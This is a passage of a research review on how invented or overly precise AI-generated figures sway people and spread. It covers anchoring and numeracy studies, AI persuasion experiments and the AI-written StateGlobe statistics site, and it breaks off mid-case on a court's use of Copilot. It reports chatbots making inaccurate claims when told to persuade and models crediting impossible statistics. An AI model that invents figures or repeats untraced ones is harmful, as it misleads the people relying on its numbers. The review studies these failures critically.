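An experiment with jewelers and a diamond necklace produced similar curves. In both experiments, the evidence that the experts' curve bent more than the amateurs' fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.067 and 0.083), so the exact peak is uncertain. A third experiment showed that cents alone did not explain the experts' reaction. Estate agents would pay an average of €19.6 million for a chemical plant when the asking price was €26,000,000, €22.0 million when it was €25,750,000, and €19.9 million when it was €25,748,637.

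Participants also rated the seller's competence. Amateurs rated sellers with more precise prices as more competent, while experts did so only up to a certain level of precision. These ratings statistically explained both groups' responses. Loschelder and colleagues used the precision of participants' counteroffers as a sign of a finer mental scale, but it did not explain the responses. This supports the conversational account, at least for negotiations.

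The experts' suspicion was easy to overcome with an explanation. In a fourth experiment, car salespeople and mechanics said how much they would pay for a used Peugeot. The two groups had worked with cars for about the same length of time, but the mechanics rarely negotiated sales. In one version, the seller gave a price down to the cent and explained that it was an expert's appraisal, adjusted for inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use.

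| Asking price | Salespeople would pay | Mechanics would pay |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €22,447 | €21,875 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,931 | €23,285 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €20,929 | €23,586 |
| The same, with an explanation | €23,350 | €24,222 |

Including cents had put the seller at a disadvantage with salespeople, but the explanation removed most of that disadvantage. This result is worrying because a chatbot can easily write a plausible explanation for a fabricated figure. An experienced subscription manager who would otherwise question 73.4% might accept it if it came with an explanation about churn in the first three months.

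The founder is closer to the amateurs, since she has never run a subscription business. But a buyer has a reason to resist an asking price, and the founder has no such reason to resist a chatbot's estimate, so the sums in these experiments can't predict how far the estimate would shift her judgment. The number of digits that makes an expert suspicious may also differ for percentages.

### Precise figures from an AI

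In *When do you trust AI?*, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) tested the effect of precise figures in five studies of AI recommendations to consumers. Precise information led to more favorable evaluations and stronger intentions to act than imprecise information did. In three of the studies, greater trust statistically accounted for the effect. The effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the quality of the products it recommended.

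This seems to contradict the DVD experiment, in which precision from a computer made no difference. The results may differ because people treat an AI that makes recommendations more like a speaker than like a program that averages prices, or because they expect an AI to calculate its figures and so take a decimal as a sign of calculation. The studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured evaluations and intentions, while Zhang and Schwarz measured how far people adjusted an estimate.

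Nobody appears to have repeated these studies with a current chatbot. Kim and colleagues published theirs before the release of ChatGPT, and the later experiments address the question indirectly. In one, executives became more likely to use decimals after consulting ChatGPT, but the researchers did not vary the precision of its figures.

Recent interviews suggest that numbers still appeal to people. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) discussed ways for a chatbot to indicate how reliable its answers are, and saw numerical confidence values as more precise. One said they would feel safer with a percentage when asking about a drug. Several switched between ideas of what the confidence meant during a single interview. The interviews covered only what people said they would like, so they do not measure how a percentage changes people's judgment.

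### Many claims at once

A chatbot seldom gives a number alone, and may present 73.4% alongside the size of the pet market, a competitor's growth and the average order value. The quantity of facts can also make a reply persuasive. The largest experiments on this effect concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK rate a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to one of 19 models, and rate the statement again. The models tried to persuade them using one of eight strategies.

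Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies and found that presenting a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The same instruction made some models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it followed the instruction, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about two per conversation to roughly nine or ten. Another AI model rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

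The false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims, not what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole experiment, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

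A false claim may still persuade as well as a true one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people such as champion debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

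The models' advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the models to messages of human length, written at human speed. These limits cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. They also changed the length and pace of the conversation, so the result doesn't prove that the drop in claims alone removed the advantage.

Both sets of experiments group statistics with other facts in their main analyses. A claim that a policy would cost £2.3 billion counts the same as a claim about which party introduced it. The results therefore can't show whether numbers are more persuasive than other facts, or whether "£2.3 billion" is more persuasive than "about £2 billion".

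Most of the persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An invented retention rate could last longer, because once the founder has typed it into her spreadsheet, it stays there until somebody changes it.

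## How numeracy affects what readers make of AI figures

Two founders could read the same figure of 73.4% and change their estimates by different amounts. The difference may come partly from *numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages and probabilities. Dieckmann (2008) writes in *Numeracy* that a basic grasp of numbers is arguably as important as reading ability in finance and health care. Experiments only partly support the idea that numerate readers are harder to mislead with invented figures, and few of those experiments involve AI.

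### Testing numeracy and asking about it

Researchers either test people's numeracy or ask people to rate their own. Yoon and Fong (2016) did both in *Numeric Competencies and Anchoring Biases*. One of the eight questions on their objective test asks how many of 1,000 people would be expected to get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%. Their self-rating scale also has eight questions, such as "how good are you working with fractions?", and the score is the sum of the ratings.

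The two scores had a correlation of 0.41 in one experiment and 0.46 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Short questionnaires are noisy, and correcting for this would raise the correlations to roughly 0.5 and 0.6, but many people would still rank differently on the two measures. A self-rating reflects how people feel about numbers as well as what they can do with them. Someone who hated math at school may rate herself low but answer 100 without hesitation, while someone who works with spreadsheets all day may rate himself highly and get the question wrong.

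### Format, feelings and a five-cent loss

*Numeracy and decision making* (Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2006) reports four studies of how numeracy affects judgment. Less numerate people's judgments depended more on whether a fact had a positive or negative framing (for example, "44% of customers stay" or "56% of customers leave"). Irrelevant feelings also influenced them more. General intelligence did not explain these differences.

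One study used bowls of jelly beans. A bowl with 9 red beans in 100, for example, has more red beans than a bowl with 1 in 10, but a lower chance of drawing one (9% against 10%). According to the British Psychological Society, seeing more red beans swayed students who were less numerate, even though the odds were poorer.

Another study compared percentages with frequencies, such as "10%" and "10 out of 100". According to slides from Decision Research, where Peters worked, less numerate people rated a risk at 2.5 on average when they saw a percentage and more than a point higher when they saw a frequency. Highly numerate people gave nearly the same rating either way. A less numerate founder may therefore worry less when a chatbot writes "a 10% chance of failure" than when it writes "10 in 100 shops like yours fail".

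High numeracy has its own drawback. Peters and colleagues found that highly numerate people tend to draw stronger or more precise feelings from numbers and comparisons between them, which can sometimes lead to worse decisions. The standard example is a pair of bets. Both give a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9, but with the other 29 chances in 36, one bet pays nothing and the other loses 5 cents. Their average payoffs are

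no-loss bet: 9 × 7/36 = $1.75

loss bet: 9 × 7/36 − 0.05 × 29/36 ≈ $1.71

The no-loss bet is better, yet highly numerate people tended to find the loss bet more attractive, probably because comparing $9 with 5 cents makes $9 feel like a lot. A numerate founder could make a similar mistake with an invented figure. If she compares the chatbot's 73.4% with the 44% for pet brands, she may conclude that her shop will be exceptional, but the comparison is meaningless because the 73.4% has no basis.

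Later studies suggest that these effects exist but are small. Zhu and Feldman repeated all four studies with 860 Americans online. When they split people into high and low numeracy, as Peters and colleagues had, they found the expected differences for framing, the jelly beans and the bets, but not for percentages and frequencies. All four differences appeared when they used the full range of scores. In the split analysis, numeracy's influence on framing accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments, and its influence on the bets for about 2%.

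Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, tested 209 Polish speakers and found no significant influence of numeracy on framing or on ratings of the bets. This is weak evidence against the original findings, because 209 people are probably too few to detect effects of 1% or 2%. In an unplanned analysis, more numerate people did find the loss bet more attractive than the no-loss bet.

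Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, concluded that highly numerate people combine complex numerical information when they form preferences, while less numerate people respond more superficially to non-numerical information. If this applies to AI outputs, a chatbot's confident tone should influence less numerate readers more, and the figure itself should have more influence on numerate readers. Numeracy does not protect against all biases, however. Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, found that some well-known inconsistencies in choices about risk became more common as numerical ability increased.

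### Are numerate people harder to anchor?

Earlier studies had found no link between numeracy and anchoring, Yoon and Fong noted. They suspected that a link might depend on the kind of anchor, so they tested three kinds in each of two experiments, with 216 and 353 people. Some participants saw a number from the experimenters before estimating a fact, such as the length of the Mississippi. Others answered questions that bring a related number to mind. For example, people may estimate the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water. A third group saw a price before saying how much they would pay for a product. The table shows how people with higher scores on the objective numeracy test differed from the rest.

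| Source of the anchor | Experiment with 216 people | Experiment with 353 people |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters, before a factual estimate | No clear difference | Less anchoring |
| The person's own memory | More anchoring | More anchoring |
| A price, before an offer to buy | Less anchoring | No clear difference |

The two results in the top row are easily compatible, although only one was statistically significant. The estimated effects were 0.119 and 0.161, with standard errors of about 0.06, so the smaller one just missed significance. The result for remembered anchors is the most consistent. Yoon and Fong suggest that numerate people make more use of a relevant number they have recalled. But the measure was the distance between estimate and anchor, which doesn't show whose estimates were more accurate.

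Welsh (2021), in *Does anything predict anchoring bias?*, looked for traits that make people resistant to anchoring. The 301 participants saw pictures of 150 to 350 small circles, said whether the number of circles was above or below an anchor, and then estimated the number. The anchors were 50% and 150% of the true number. Estimates after the high anchor were higher than those after the low one by 18% of the true number, an anchoring index of 0.18.

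Welsh combined two tests of numerical ability and a self-rating into a single score. People with higher scores anchored slightly less (r = −0.16), and the score accounted for less than 3% of the differences in anchoring between people. It still predicted anchoring better than the many other measures tested, including memory, personality, decision style and attention. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% probability takes about 300 people, which may be why smaller studies often don't find one.

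Another reason is that researchers can't reliably measure how susceptible a person is to anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, collected data from 41 studies with 9,825 people. If some people were generally easy to anchor, those who moved far toward the anchor on one question should have done so on the others, but the average correlation between questions was only 0.126.

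This noise hides real relationships. With k questions and an average correlation r between them, the reliability of the total score is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The median study had six questions, which gives its anchoring score a reliability of 0.756/1.63, or about 0.46. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so even with a perfect numeracy test, a true correlation of −0.30 with numeracy would appear as about −0.20. The null results therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit from numeracy. Researchers would also get null results if everyone were about equally easy to anchor.

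Knowing the subject may also reduce anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, found less anchoring among people who said they knew more about the topic. It also found that the anchor's precision had little or no effect, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that have found one.

### What people think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well 301 Americans could judge whether an AI's answers were likely to be right. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

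In one experiment, 122 people saw the explanations the models normally gave but not the models' internal probabilities, which Steyvers and colleagues used for comparison. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better, and the chance that a right answer received a higher probability than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Right answer rated higher, model | Right answer rated higher, people |
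|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 78% | 59% |

People's estimates of how likely GPT-3.5's answers were to be correct were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the model's own estimates. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from people's overconfidence in the model. People were also little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

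The other experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a level of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies. So the three paragraphs about loyal pet owners that follow the 73.4% figure don't give the founder a reason to trust it more.

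The gap may be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose many questions the models were unsure about. The small GPT-4o model got 63% of the chosen questions right, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. People who based their expectations on ordinary questions would have overestimated it on this harder set. The models are also old, though that doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

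The experiments asked people how well they knew each subject but did not measure their numeracy. Those who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right were no better calibrated about whether GPT-3.5's answers were correct than the rest, with calibration errors of 0.289 and 0.292.

### What people take 85% to mean

Chatbots could help by displaying their confidence, but a percentage is useful only if readers know what it is a percentage of. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Greta Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, surveyed 1,000 adults and ran an experiment with 5,151 more. In the interviews, participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, with displays such as "85%" and "30%".

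They understood the percentage in several ways. Suppose an answer contains ten claims and the display reads 85%:

- If 85% is the chance that the answer is right, there is a 15% chance that it is wrong.
- If it is the share of the answer that is right, one or two of the ten claims are probably false.
- If it is the share taken from the cited source, most of the answer matches the source, which may itself be wrong.

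One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had calculated them. That complaint is reasonable, since a model may just write one of a few values it uses often. Words are no clearer. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) found that language models put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people.

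The survey covered people who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they sometimes checked a chatbot's answers, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. They mostly looked for information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods, yet 72% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about financial planning, and 79% when it was unsure about health.

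In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one question with a right or wrong answer. The topics were how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block under a force of 4 newtons, and the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator or only source icons. The others showed high or low confidence as a percentage (85% or 30%), a label, a speech bubble, or a sentence with source icons.

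People rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. These averages combine all four ways of showing confidence, but there was no significant difference between the effect of percentages and that of the other three. If people had taken the percentages (85% for high confidence and 30% for low) literally and spread the five ratings evenly from 0% to 100%, the gap would have been 2.2 points instead of 0.15. In the same analysis, the gap between right and wrong answers was about as small, with average ratings of 3.77 and 3.62.

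Although most interviewees preferred percentages to labels, the percentage display received the lowest trust ratings in the experiment. Its ratings were significantly lower than those for confidence labels and source icons, but only by about 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. The percentage group included people who saw 30% as well as those who saw 85%, so the result doesn't show that an 85% display reduces trust.

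The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence display, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The type of display no longer made a significant difference.

The participants viewed a screenshot and had no decision to make, so they may have paid less attention to the display than someone with money at stake. The researchers also measured opinions of the answer, not how much it changed an estimate. They recorded age and education but did not test numeracy, so the results can't show whether numerate people took the percentages more literally.

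### Numeracy and chatbot figures

No published study appears to have tested whether numeracy changes how much people rely on a chatbot's figures, though a few have come close. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans that included three numerical reasoning tasks. But the survey mainly used a questionnaire about trust, with statements such as "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people", and did not measure how people responded to particular figures.

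*Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* surveyed patients on how comfortable they would be with an AI predicting a patient's risk of suicide. Among those who rated their numeracy higher, 13% said "very comfortable", compared with 3.5% of the others. About two-thirds of each group were uncomfortable. Patients rated their own numeracy, and the survey measured their comfort with AI predictions rather than the predictions' influence on them.

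Health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information, is related to numeracy. In *But it sounded confident*, people's ratings of their own health literacy were not significantly associated with their trust in a chatbot's medical advice. It is unknown whether a similar result would hold for objective numeracy and trust in a business forecast.

Researchers could adapt the design that Dzieżyk, Hetmańczuk and Traczyk used in *Algorithm Aversion*, a study that also examined numeracy. Participants estimated how 46 real Polish students had ranked on a math test and could compare their estimates with an algorithm's. Repeating this procedure with a chatbot's figures would show how far people with different numeracy scores adjust their estimates. Röseler and colleagues note that researchers can measure this adjustment reliably in advice experiments, unlike susceptibility to anchoring,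 so such a test would have a better chance of finding an effect.

Until someone tests how numeracy affects readers of chatbot replies, predictions about it are inferences from older research. Less numerate readers may depend more on a reply's tone and format, while numerate readers may resist an arbitrary number slightly better but read too much into a comparison. Numeracy has a more certain use when a reply includes a calculation. If a chatbot claims that losing 7% of customers a month leaves 73.4% after six months, a numerate founder can find the mistake, but only if she redoes the calculation. In the experiment with the block, the wrong answer came from multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and people were not detectably better at spotting that mistake than at spotting a wrong drug dose.

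## How invented figures spread through websites, reports and other AI systems

Suppose the dog-food founder writes a blog post about her plans and mentions that pet subscriptions keep 73.4% of their customers for six months. A year later, a man planning a cat-food subscription asks a chatbot with web search for the same rate. The chatbot finds her post and replies "73.4%", with a link.

The link makes the 73.4% look grounded, but it shows only where this chatbot found the number. The founder got it from another chatbot, and nobody has counted any customers since, so the figure is still baseless.

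Web search does little to prevent this. *Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes how ChatGPT rewrites a question as several search queries, collects and ranks candidate pages, and opens a few to support its answer. This process selects pages that fit the question. A short post that states a six-month retention rate for pet subscriptions fits very well, perhaps better than a long industry report with the real figure somewhere inside.

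The source that passes on an invented figure can be a corporate report as well as a blog. A KPMG report on AI was full of AI hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026). A Pew Research Center study of about 490,000 English web pages found signs of AI writing in 35% of those published since ChatGPT's launch, according to Webrazzi's *ChatGPT’nin çıkışından sonra yayımlanan web sayfalarının yüzde 35’i yapay zeka izleri taşıyor* (2026). Many of these pages may be accurate, but later searches can retrieve any invented figures they contain.

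### A website of made-up statistics

Metehan Yesilyurt tracked invented figures from their creation. In March 2026 he launched StateGlobe, a website written entirely by an AI model. It resembles the statistics portal Statista and covers online marketing, e-commerce and web technology in 200 countries. Yesilyurt now works at Peec AI, whose customers want to appear in AI answers, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

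His launch post, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026), describes a program that combined 300 topics with 200 countries and prompted a small OpenAI model to write five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers for each combination. He asked for projections for 2026 "based on industry trends". In his October account, he instead reports 50,000 pages, a larger model, GPT-4.1, and a total cost of about $50, which includes 15,000 list articles he added later. He did not check any of the numbers. The model may have reproduced a few real ones, but a reader could not tell which.

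The homepage carried a notice that the site was an AI-generated experiment. Yesilyurt encoded the notice so that people could read it in a browser but AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, could not. ChatGPT therefore had less information about the site than a careful human visitor.

Google listed almost the whole site within a week, but its visibility in search results collapsed after two Google updates. ChatGPT kept using the site. In the 30 days before the October account, the site received about 72,000 requests from ChatGPT-User, the program that opens a page while ChatGPT is answering someone. ChatGPT had also sent it more than 10,000 visits since March. More than 330 other websites linked to it, including those of Shopify, DHL and Bluehost.

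Some of the numbers reached professional documents. In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), Yesilyurt lists an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic paper, an Indian business publication and a report from a Canadian community of influencers. According to KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026), he calls the process "citation laundering" because each new citation makes the data look more trustworthy without making it any truer.

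The traffic figures may be inflated, because any program can call itself ChatGPT-User. Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake* describes a new website where only 6 of 33 supposed visits by AI assistants were real. If the same share applied to StateGlobe, about 13,000 of the 72,000 requests would be genuine. In March, Yesilyurt checked such visits against OpenAI's published internet addresses, but the October count comes from the hosting company Cloudflare.

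A request also shows only that ChatGPT opened a page, and ChatGPT may not have repeated any of the page's numbers. Some of the 330 websites may link to StateGlobe because they wrote about the experiment. KIberblick adds that outsiders can't verify the measurements, that Yesilyurt doesn't identify the academic paper, and that he studied only ChatGPT. The experiment is good evidence that invented statistics can spread this widely for $50, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

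### What gets picked up

Other tests have had mixed results. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* reports that a BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested whether AI search services would cite posts about ten harmless, made-up topics, including a product, a place and an abstract concept. The researchers published a post about each topic on YouTube and on the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN. They put three questions per topic to ten services every day for seven days, which gave 2,100 responses. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts most widely, while DeepSeek cited none. Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four services that search the English-language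 web cited the made-up concept within a week, but most of the other topics did not appear in them.

So AI systems don't always repeat what a false page says. These tests also used invented subjects, for which no genuine page could exist, but a made-up figure about pet subscriptions would compete with Recharge's reports.

### When every assistant agrees

Invented or untraceable statistics circulated long before chatbots. *Zombie Stats* (Grenfell, 2026) examined the answers that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Google's AI Overviews gave to 200 questions that call for a number, and traced 1,285 of the statistics in those answers through their citations. Fewer than half led to a study that gave the same figure. All five assistants repeated the claim that 44% of salespeople give up after one follow-up attempt, for which Grenfell could find no study.

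Trakkr, which published this research, sells tools for tracking how AI systems describe companies. Failing to find the original study doesn't prove that a figure is invented, since the study may have gone offline. But the 44% figure shows that five assistants can agree on a number that nobody can trace.

Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose a founder has no idea whether more than half of customers stay for six months, and consults sources that are right about such questions 80% of the time. If three independent sources all say yes, the chance that they are right is

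0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98%

If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 80%, because the copies add no information.

Models can treat copies of a claim as independent confirmation. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* reports that directories copied one 2018 review of the marketing agency, and that AI answers then mentioned its "high account manager turnover". The agency concluded that the models took the copies as corroboration. It then published its own staff retention figure, 79.2%, and Perplexity cited it the same day. This is one company's account of its own reputation, but it suggests that a page needs little for a search tool to cite its number. The agency's figure presumably came from its staff records, but an invented one could have looked the same.

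### Four sources that disagree

A model that reads several pages could still protect its user by detecting bad statistics in one of them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran more than a million trials to test whether models do this. They used Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst gave conflicting figures, and was asked for its best estimate. The three scenarios covered a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, and the number of people in a county who had a disease.

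The main comparison concerned only the wording of the analyst's message. The analyst gave a figure alone, a figure with a sensible description of the method, or a figure with technical jargon that didn't suit the task. The sensible description came with valid statistics, impossible statistics or no statistics.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence by adapting the weight on advice, replacing the first estimate with the average of the other sources. If the analyst says 75% and the other sources say 45%, 48% and 45%, the others average 46%. A model that answers 60% gives the analyst a weight of (60 − 46) / (75 − 46), or about 0.48.

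### An interval 58 times too narrow

In the retention scenario, the analyst studied 2,400 customer accounts and found that 75% stayed. The valid version gave a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%, while the impossible version gave 74.97% to 75.03%, a range only 0.06 percentage points wide.

The usual formula for a percentage shows what is possible. With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the margin of error is

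1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0173

or 1.73 points either way. The interval should therefore run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of almost 3.5 points. (The analyst's valid interval is wider still, which is plausible because the message mentions a correction for comparing several customer groups.) The impossible interval has a margin of 0.03 points, about 58 times too small. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample, the analyst would need about 58² times as many accounts, or roughly 8 million.

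The other impossible statistics take more expertise to spot. The advertising test compared seven regions that had the campaign with seven that didn't. There are 3,432 ways to choose which seven of the 14 regions get the campaign, so the type of test the analyst used can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the p-value in the message was 0.00003. The disease estimate included a correlation of 0.97 between measurements too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

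### Caught alone, believed in company

When the models reviewed the analyst's message alone, with instructions to check the statistics, they criticized every message, including the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley therefore counted only reviews that named the flaw. The models identified the narrow interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. Five of them identified the impossible correlation in 75% to 97%, but GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. No model identified the impossible p-value in more than 23% of reviews.

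In the four-source chat, impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones. For example, if the description alone had a weight of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.55. The unsuitable jargon had hardly any influence.

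The 74% is an average, and results varied widely between scenarios. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, across all patterns of agreement. On retention, Sonnet 4.5 gave the analyst a share of 44% with no statistics, 66% with valid ones and 44% with the impossible interval. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also gave the impossible interval almost no credit. But on disease, all six models gave the analyst a larger share with the impossible correlation than with the valid one. Five of them usually detected that flaw when shown the message alone, so this result is the clearest evidence that they fail to use an ability they have. In the advertising scenario, most models didn't recognize the flaw.

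A model may notice a problem with a number and still accept it. The five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the narrow interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases. In one trial, the analyst claimed 49% retention and the others averaged about 82%. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but settled on 52% to 55%, which gives the analyst more than 80% of the weight.

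Measurements of internal activity in Qwen and OLMo support the same conclusion. Simple classifiers trained on this activity could separate valid from impossible statistics when the message appeared alone, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88 (0.5 is chance). In the four-source chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. Some trace of the distinction may remain in a form that such classifiers can't detect.

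### Telling the model to check

Pradhan and Goley then tried adding instructions. A general request to think critically made little difference. They also tested a prompt telling the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and a checklist of the exact checks that would expose the flaws. The table shows the analyst's weight first with impossible statistics, then with valid ones.

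| Model | No added instruction | Told to verify statistics | Given the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

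Telling the models to verify statistics lowered every model's trust in valid figures as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, which seems too strong for some models. Opus 4.5, for example, lowered the weight of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics for all six models. But only someone who already knows what is wrong can write such a checklist, and two of the models trusted the impossible statistics more when given it.

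### Asking another AI

If the founder pastes 73.4% into a second chatbot and asks whether it is right, the chatbot's agreement adds little evidence that it is. The second chatbot may search the web, find the same page as the first and return the same number. If it compares several sources, it may still accept the figure because it comes with a confident description of a method.

The second chatbot's criticism may not add much either, since the six models also found fault with valid statistics. A specific objection is more useful because the founder can check it herself. For example, if the chatbot objects that 2,400 accounts can't produce an interval 0.06 points wide, she can do the calculation above. She is more likely to get a specific objection if she gives it one claim at a time.

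Statistical checks can catch impossible figures, but they can't expose an invented retention rate of 73.4%, because that number is plausible. The founder needs to find out who counted the customers. Software could do this if figures carried machine-checkable records of their source. Without such records, she can ask the second chatbot to trace the figure to the original count and then open the source herself.

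AI systems can sometimes trace a false claim to its source. *Spreading misinformation by trusting ChatGPT* (Boris, 2025) describes a blog post that repeated a false claim from OpenAI's o3 model and cited only ChatGPT. When the writer David Barry investigated, GPT-5 traced the claim to that post and recommended treating it as a rumor. However, the post had openly named ChatGPT, whereas StateGlobe hid its notice from the crawlers.

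## Cases in courts, government, medicine and business

Few of the AI errors that judges, reporters and charities have documented in professional work involve invented statistics, though people often cite them as examples. Some involve references to research that nobody carried out. Others involve a real figure with the wrong date or source, or a number that a model took from the wrong place in a document. There is also rarely proof that anyone made a decision because of the number.

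### A damages estimate in a New York court

The most detailed record comes from a dispute over a family trust. The trust's assets included a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which the trustee, Susan Weber, sold in January 2022 for $485,000. Her nephew Owen Weber, the beneficiary, argued that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss from the delay by assuming that a sale in 2004 had left $250,000 to invest and using the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund to estimate how that sum would have grown.

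The judge, Jonathan Schopf, wrote in *Matter of Weber* (2024) that Ranson had cross-checked his calculations with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot. Ranson could not remember what he had asked it, name the sources it had used or explain how it had reached its answer.

Schopf himself asked Copilot, on a court computer, for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from December 31, 2004 through January 31, 2021. It returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's number. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and "a little more than $951,000.00". Schopf wrote that the variations were not large, but that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

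The highest and lowest answers are about $2,800 apart, or 0.3%. That is enough to make the cents false precision, but it reveals little about how far the answers were from the truth. All three imply growth of about 8.65% a year, so they could share an error in that rate. Unlike the dog-food founder's retention rate, this figure has a right answer, which anyone can calculate from the fund's past returns:

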